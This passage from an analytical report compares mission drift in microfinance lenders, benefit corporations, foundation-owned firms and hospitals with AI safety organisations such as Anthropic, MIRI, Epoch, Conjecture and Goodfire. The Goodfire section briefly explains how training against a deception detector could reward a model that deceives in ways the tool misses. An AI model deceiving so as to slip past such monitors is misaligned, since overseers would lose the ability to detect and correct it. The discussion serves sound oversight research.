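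The first lender still serves every poor client it had, and may use the profit on the larger loans to keep doing so. The second has turned away a third of its poor clients. Only the second has drifted, but nobody could tell that from the average loan size.

Average loan size can also rise without any new clients. CGAP, a microfinance research group, explains in *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* that a lender's first loans to a client are small because it does not yet trust the client to repay, and that the loans grow as the client builds a good record. CGAP calls it "a serious mistake" to treat a rising average as proof of drift. Mersland, who worked on both studies, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that converted lenders might have moved to wealthier clients, or might have gained enough funding to give their existing clients the loans they needed.

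Armendáriz and Szafarz instead judge drift against the lender's stated mission. If a lender promised to reduce poverty, the obvious measures are how many poor people it serves and whether they become less poor. The published figures do not show whether the 66 lenders drifted by those measures.

### Benefit corporations and companies owned by foundations

There is much less evidence on the structures that AI companies have chosen. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) studied venture capital investment in public benefit corporations (PBCs). They found that investors increasingly accept that PBCs can earn a reasonable return, though PBC status may be a secondary factor in investment decisions. They expected investment to stay concentrated in small, new companies for some time. Anthropic's listing has since shown that a PBC can raise vast sums.

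Dorff and colleagues measured investment, so a founder can use their results to judge whether PBC status scares off investors. They didn't measure whether the companies delivered the benefit they had promised, which is what a donor would want to know. If investors hardly care about the status, it could even be because they don't expect it to cost them anything.

Dorff later concluded that the benefit corporation laws are "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". They help managers who already want to serve a public purpose, but do little to compel those who don't. Joo (2026), in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, agrees and is more pessimistic about what this means for the laws. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, a study of listed companies, likewise finds that the standard legal rules are too limited to make the commitment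 to a public purpose fully credible. All three conclusions rest largely on how the law works. Nobody seems to have compared what PBCs and similar ordinary companies do for the public over several years, which is the study founders and donors most need.

Companies owned by foundations have a longer record. Denmark has many of them, including the brewer Carlsberg. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) define the owners as independent, self-governing foundations with no owners of their own. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares Danish companies owned by foundations with those that have other owners. The foundations rarely sold their stakes, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour.

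Less debt and patient owners should make it easier for a company to delay a profitable but risky product. But a company can plan decades ahead and still harm the public, and low management turnover may reflect either stability or a board reluctant to dismiss anyone. The comparison also cannot show that foundation ownership caused the caution, since cautious founders may be more likely to leave their companies to foundations.

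The study also has a conflict of interest. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum*, a correction published the following year, that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk and Lundbeck foundations, had helped to fund the research project. Scholars who depend on foundations for data and money may be slow to look for the foundations' faults. The funding doesn't make the figures wrong, but readers should have known about it from the start.

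### Is AI safety research like a hospital?

Much of the healthcare studies' strength comes from their sample sizes. Joynt and colleagues could estimate the change in death rates to within about 0.35 percentage points because they had 237 conversions. With three conversions and equally noisy data, the margin of error would be about nine times as wide (√(237 ÷ 3) ≈ 8.9), or roughly 3 percentage points, so a serious effect could easily go unnoticed. Timing is also a problem, because the harm in Picone and colleagues' study appeared one to two years after conversion, and Apollo and Luthien have not been companies that long.

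AI safety research also has no equivalent of a death rate. Ronald and colleagues say that nursing home quality has no "gold standard" either, but inspectors can at least count pressure ulcers, whereas nobody can count the catastrophes that a research group prevented. Possible substitutes such as revenue, published papers and numbers of users can mislead in the same way as the average loan. A company's sales of monitoring tools may double because more businesses now catch dangerous behaviour, or because the company has moved on to customers with easier problems. To tell these apart, someone, preferably an outsider, has to look at which problems the staff work on and what they have stopped doing. The reason to prefer an outsider is what happened to the home nursing agencies' ratings.

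The customers also differ. Patients may be unable to judge a hospital, but they and their families want them to get better. An AI developer that pays for a safety test may be the source of the danger, and it may prefer a lenient result, as the plants in the Gujarat audit trial did. The closest parallel in healthcare is care that someone other than the patient pays for. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mainly in homes that got an above-average share of their revenue from Medicare, where the money depended less on patients' choices. The public has even less influence over an AI evaluator, because it neither pays for the test nor chooses who does it.

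The healthcare evidence may therefore understate the pressure to drift on evaluators that depend on developers' fees, and overstate it for a company that sells monitoring tools to businesses with a strong interest in catching their own AI agents' mistakes. Safety researchers can also leave more easily than a nursing assistant on a short-staffed ward, because many could find another job within weeks if their employer gave up the work they joined to do.

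## Have AI safety organisations kept to their missions?

An AI safety organisation that drifts from its mission will rarely say so. Outsiders have to infer it from signs that can all be misleading: the organisation's stated purpose, the share of its staff and money that goes to safety, what it publishes, which promises it keeps, and whether it ever gives up something for the sake of safety.

### What can outsiders measure?

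An organisation's stated purpose is the easiest sign of mission drift to check, but the least informative. According to an essay from The Fletcher School, OpenAI's removal of safety from its mission statement explicitly signals that it now puts profits above safe products. But OpenAI's charter still puts the mission first in decisions about safety. Anthropic kept the same public benefit in its charter through all the policy changes described below, so checking the charter would reveal neither the promises it loosened nor its later caution.

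Staffing and spending show more directly what an organisation does, but the figures are hard to interpret. If a company grows from 100 people to 5,000 and its safety staff from 30 to 500, the safety share falls from 30% to 10% even though far more people work on safety. The share is a better guide to the company's priorities, while the headcount better indicates how much safety research gets done. It is also hard to separate safety staff from product staff by job title, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is both alignment research and product development.

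Publication counts can understate or overstate an organisation's work on its mission. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default, partly because publishing it could help others build dangerous AI sooner. Anyone judging MIRI by its paper count would have thought it was winding down, though its researchers were still at work. Companies are tempted to publish more, since papers attract customers and recruits.

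Counting kept promises favours organisations that promise little, and it treats trivial and serious failures alike. Anthropic (2026) admits that under the first version of its safety policy it finished one round of tests three days late, which hardly matters. A count of broken promises also misses cases where an organisation rewrites a promise before it falls due. In May 2025, eight days before it began applying its next security standard, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published the change and called it minor.

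The best evidence that an organisation has kept to its mission is a choice in which it gave up money or a competitive lead when it didn't have to. Anthropic's chief executive writes that the company has tried to put "prudence over profit" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*) and has often given up revenue or part of its lead (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Outsiders can seldom check this, because they don't know what the other choice would have earned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. At other times it has no choice, so its actions in those cases aren't evidence of its priorities.

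No public dataset appears to track these signs across AI safety organisations. The Future of Life Institute records the legal structure of eight AI companies, but legal structure can't show whether a company has drifted from its purpose, and none of the eight is a small research group. A useful dataset would record what each organisation told its first supporters and what its staff worked on each year, and it would include organisations that have since closed.

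### Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compared

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) is the most direct attempt to link legal form to conduct. The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of large technology companies, published this guest research by a law professor on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed its shares. The paper compares Google, an ordinary company, with OpenAI, which has changed form twice, and Anthropic, a PBC with an outside trust. All three say they want AI to benefit humanity. Lévesque concludes that they all resolve any tension between that aim and their financial interest in favour of the money.

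In a comparison of cases, Lévesque sets out the three structures, assesses the companies' practices against their stated missions, and then considers how outsiders could enforce those missions. The differences between the companies, and OpenAI's changes over time, are meant to show whether structure affects conduct. She attributes the common result to the enormous amounts of capital AI takes, citing Anthropic's operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

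Comparing three companies cannot isolate the effect of legal form, because they also differ in age, size, founders and sources of money, any of which could explain a difference in conduct. If all three do put money first, they may do so for different reasons. Google, for example, pays for much of its AI work out of advertising profits, so a need to attract investors explains its behaviour less well than it explains Anthropic's.

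OpenAI's changes of legal form allow a comparison of the same organisation before and after, which makes them look more promising as evidence. But OpenAI also grew from a small laboratory into an enormous business over the same years, and there is no otherwise identical organisation that stayed a nonprofit to compare it with. The better hospital studies covered hundreds of conversions and had a comparison group.

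A finding that all three behave alike could also mean that legal form has no effect, or that competition overwhelms its effect. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, supports a version of the second explanation. It identifies the surrounding technology industry, rather than traditional shareholders, as perhaps the biggest threat to the missions of private AI companies. OpenAI's staff, for example, did more than its shareholders' votes to bring Altman back in 2023. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hire from the same pool of engineers and compete for the same customers, whatever their charters require.

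Legal form might also affect how often a company puts its mission first, which a single verdict on each company would not show. A researcher could test this by listing decisions in which mission and money conflicted, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, and asking judges whether each decision put the mission first, without telling them which company made it. The list would need to be long, because if a company put its mission first in 20% of such conflicts, a sample of ten would include no decision that did so about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

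Lévesque's conclusion is most useful as a warning against assuming that an unusual charter produces unusual behaviour. A single good counterexample would disprove it as a universal claim, and Anthropic provided a possible one 11 days later.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop training or releasing such models if its safeguards fell short.

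On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the two versions in detail.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | No such commitment |
| Security against state-level thieves | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
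| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels beyond current abilities | Set out for the next level only |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once AI can do a junior researcher's job | One higher threshold, and no promise of such a case |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | In force | Still in force |
| Reports on overall risk | Not required | Every three to six months, including some models used only inside Anthropic |
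| Public safety goals | No detailed roadmap | A roadmap with non-binding goals |

Anthropic also promised to try to match any competitor's safeguards that work better and cost about the same. Its board and trust must approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on Anthropic adding little to the risk others already create. In April, Anthropic gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

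The old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to cover any competitor about to reach a dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards. By 2026, Anthropic could easily have claimed that this condition was met.

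Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reports. The vote was unanimous, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, so any directors the trust had elected by then supported the change.

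A second reason, less self-serving than it sounds, is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive work or a pause. Williams and Freund accept both reasons. They first reacted negatively but came to think that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. For example, it could easily have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, but did not.

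Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. They have a good case, because Anthropic dropped its promise to stop because competitors were pressing ahead, which is mainly when such a promise is valuable. People who joined or supported the company because of the promise had little warning that a footnote might cancel it.

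The change could soon have practical consequences. Under version 3.4, one of the most serious thresholds is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research. METR recently estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. METR's measure is narrower than the policy's and uses a different baseline, so the estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic decides that it has, it must finish several security and monitoring projects and publish a report for outside review, but it does not have to stop development.

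So far Anthropic has met at least some of the goals that replaced the promise. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters. This is substantive work on a real danger, though Anthropic chose both the goal and the test.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

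On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said this was because the next generation needed "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no incident had prompted the decision.

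At the same time, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety projects from teams that make models more capable, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. They are a small share of a company that has recruited thousands, but they came from the teams it can least easily spare. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

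The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later run can presumably start from better methods.

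Lifland expects more from another experiment announced the same day, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. If Anthropic did this throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, the median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. All these numbers come from one group's model and are very uncertain. It is less uncertain that a short wait for every model would delay automation more than a single long wait that lets research continue.

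The two to three days measure the benefit to the world, but a test of drift depends on what Anthropic stood to lose. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would have risked almost half of it. It probably risked less, for the same reason that the safety benefit is small. Outsiders also don't know whether the run would otherwise have started on time, since large training runs often slip for ordinary reasons such as late chips.

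Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Share prices can move for many reasons in a day, so the rise doesn't show that the delay cost the company nothing, but it makes it harder to present the decision as a sacrifice that shareholders resented.

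Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out in September that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic announced the training delay 11 days after the listing, after it had raised the money. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, objected more constructively to some earlier, temporary slowdowns at Anthropic. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs pacing that outsiders can predict and verify, not ad hoc decisions.

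Anthropic chose to delay a training run just after removing the rule that might have required it to stop, which is still evidence against Lévesque's claim that financial interest always wins. Her claim holds only if the delay served Anthropic's commercial interests, which is possible, since better security protects its most valuable property. On the public evidence, Anthropic has loosened its promises but has recently behaved more cautiously than they require. Because the promises are looser, its supporters now depend much more on the judgement of whoever runs it.

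### MIRI gives up on research as its main plan

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed direction more than any other nonprofit in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the creation of AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky had concluded that AI might kill everyone, and the institute turned to making it safe. MIRI therefore drifted from the mission it had described to its first supporters, but it would have made no sense to keep pursuing that mission once Yudkowsky had reached this conclusion.

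For most of the next two decades MIRI was known for mathematical research on how a very capable AI would reason and make decisions. In 2020 it told supporters that a large research programme it had begun in 2017 had not worked out. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would put policy first, public communication second and research third. MIRI thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the best hope was an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI. The remaining team working on the mathematical questions left that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller.

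This was a reasoned change. MIRI still aimed to prevent an AI catastrophe, had publicly admitted that its old method was failing, and explained the new one before asking donors to pay for it. It also had no obvious financial motive. A company with shareholders could hardly have announced that its main product didn't work and that governments should ban its customers' industry.

The change did have drawbacks. An institute that campaigns for a halt has a reason to discount evidence that alignment research is going well, so its technical assessments warrant a little more caution than before. Donors who wanted to support mathematics also had to find another organisation to fund.

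### The researchers who left Epoch AI

In April 2025 three researchers from the nonprofit Epoch AI, including its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu, launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces and tasks that AI developers can use to train and test agents. Its stated aim is to automate the whole economy. Many people in AI safety were dismayed. Donors had supported Epoch partly because they thought its data would help society prepare for advanced AI, and some of its best-known staff were now trying to speed up the arrival of that AI.

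Epoch itself did not obviously drift from its mission of improving public understanding of where AI is going, and it continued to publish data on that subject. Coefficient Giving, its main funder, evidently still trusted it, since it recommended another large grant for Epoch in 2026. The company's three founders had argued publicly for some time that faster automation would be good, so the company was consistent with their views.

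This was a case of people leaving, but it shows a limit of the nonprofit form. The nondistribution constraint keeps a charity's money inside the charity but doesn't stop staff from taking what they have learned elsewhere. Charitable money helped pay for expertise that now serves a company many of the donors would never have funded. Banning such moves would be unfair to employees, and courts in California, where many AI companies are based, generally won't enforce a contract that stops someone from working for a competitor.

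A researcher who plans to leave and start a company may choose topics or clients with that company in mind while still at the nonprofit. There is no sign that this happened at Epoch, but a nonprofit could reduce the worry by asking senior staff to disclose such plans as soon as they become serious, as many already do with shareholdings.

### Conjecture's products

Conjecture was founded in London in 2022 as a for-profit company. Its founders, led by Connor Leahy, said they would do alignment research and sell products to help pay for it. They raised money from technology investors including Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. Early on, Conjecture published interpretability research and ran a programme for new alignment researchers.

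In 2023 it moved most of its effort to cognitive emulation, its term for building AI systems that reason in limited, human-like steps that people can follow. It also released a speech transcription tool. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that its research had been thin and that its commercial plans might speed up AI development.

Conjecture had said it would sell products, so the products alone are not evidence of drift. Cognitive emulation is also a recognisable safety idea, whether or not it works. The transcription tool is harder to classify. It did what the founders had promised if its revenue paid for alignment research, but if researchers spent their time improving transcription, the company was moving towards what customers would buy. Small British companies don't have to publish accounts detailed enough to show which happened, and Conjecture keeps some research private,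 which makes its output harder to judge. A charity's accounts might not have answered the question either, but its trustees would have had to describe how the spending served its purpose.

Some of Conjecture's original work continued elsewhere. Lee Sharkey, who worked on interpretability there, went on to help found Apollo Research and later joined Goodfire. A line of research can survive even when three organisations in turn change direction, so a funder who cares about the research may do better to support the researcher from one employer to the next.

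### Goodfire and Elicit after taking investment

Goodfire has raised far more than Conjecture did. It raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. It originally aimed to make neural networks understandable so that people could find and fix dangerous behaviour. It still publishes interpretability research, but it has also applied its methods to models of DNA and wants to use them to shape how models learn.

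Some safety researchers worry about the shift to using interpretability in training. If a tool can detect a pattern inside a model that usually accompanies deception, a developer could reward the model during training whenever the tool doesn't find that pattern. The model could then earn the reward either by not deceiving anyone or by deceiving in a way the tool misses, and training would reward both equally. In the second case, the developer would have a deceptive model and a tool that fails to detect its deception. Goodfire argues that understanding a model is of little use unless developers can use it to build better ones, and that careful methods can avoid the problem.

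This change could be either drift or a reasoned decision, because the scientific and commercial arguments both favour it. Developers will probably pay more for a method that improves their models than for one that finds faults in them. A fair test would be whether Goodfire keeps some detectors out of training, uses them to check the results, and publishes the cases in which training has made a detector give wrong readings. Goodfire reportedly refused an offer from OpenAI of about four times its February valuation. It may be committed to staying independent, or it may expect to be worth more soon.

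Elicit raised $22 million in February 2025, about 17 months after its spin-off from Ought. Elicit has changed less than Goodfire. Ought set out to help people reason better with machine learning, and Elicit's tool for finding, comparing and summarising scientific papers is well within that purpose. But many of Ought's donors also cared about the idea that AI whose reasoning people can check step by step would be safer than AI trained only to produce good final answers. A drug company that buys Elicit to speed up literature reviews pays for help with reasoning and may not care whether this approach makes AI safer.

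If Elicit drifts from its mission, it will therefore most likely do more of the work that customers pay for and less of the work that only donors valued. This change would not show up in its stated purpose, revenue or number of users.

### Which organisations are missing?

There is enough material to discuss MIRI, Epoch, Conjecture and Goodfire because people argued about them. Two attorneys general, a jury and several campaigns have examined OpenAI's conduct. A nonprofit with six staff gets no such attention if it slowly stops doing what it promised, or if it turns down a lucrative contract because it doesn't fit the mission. Famous failures are therefore overrepresented, and large companies probably are too.

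Organisations that close also drop out of view. The 2024 closure of Oxford's well-known Future of Humanity Institute made the news, but a small group may just stop updating its website. Suppose 20 groups start, eight close, and three of the 12 survivors have drifted. Among survivors alone, the drift rate is 25% (3 ÷ 12). The true rate is 15% (3 ÷ 20) if none of the closed groups had drifted, perhaps because they refused to change their missions to get funding, and 55% (11 ÷ 20) if all of them had.

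Comparing nonprofits with companies is also biased because founders choose the legal form, and those who expect to need a lot of capital usually start a company. Goodfire planned experiments on large models, while MIRI's mathematicians needed little beyond salaries. If companies turned out to drift more often, the cause might be their investors or expensive research that would have put a nonprofit under pressure too. OpenAI, for example, was still a nonprofit when it decided that it needed billions of dollars.

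Any comparison of nonprofits and companies also depends on how a researcher classifies organisations that have changed legal form. OpenAI was founded as a charity and now operates as a PBC, so its failures could be counted under either form. Apollo, Luthien and Elicit pose the same problem. Sorting organisations by their present form would leave only those that never converted in the nonprofit group and attribute everything that happened after a conversion to companies. Sorting them by their original form would avoid this, much as medical researchers count patients in the group they were first assigned to even if they later switch treatment. With so few organisations, reclassifying OpenAI alone could reverse the result.
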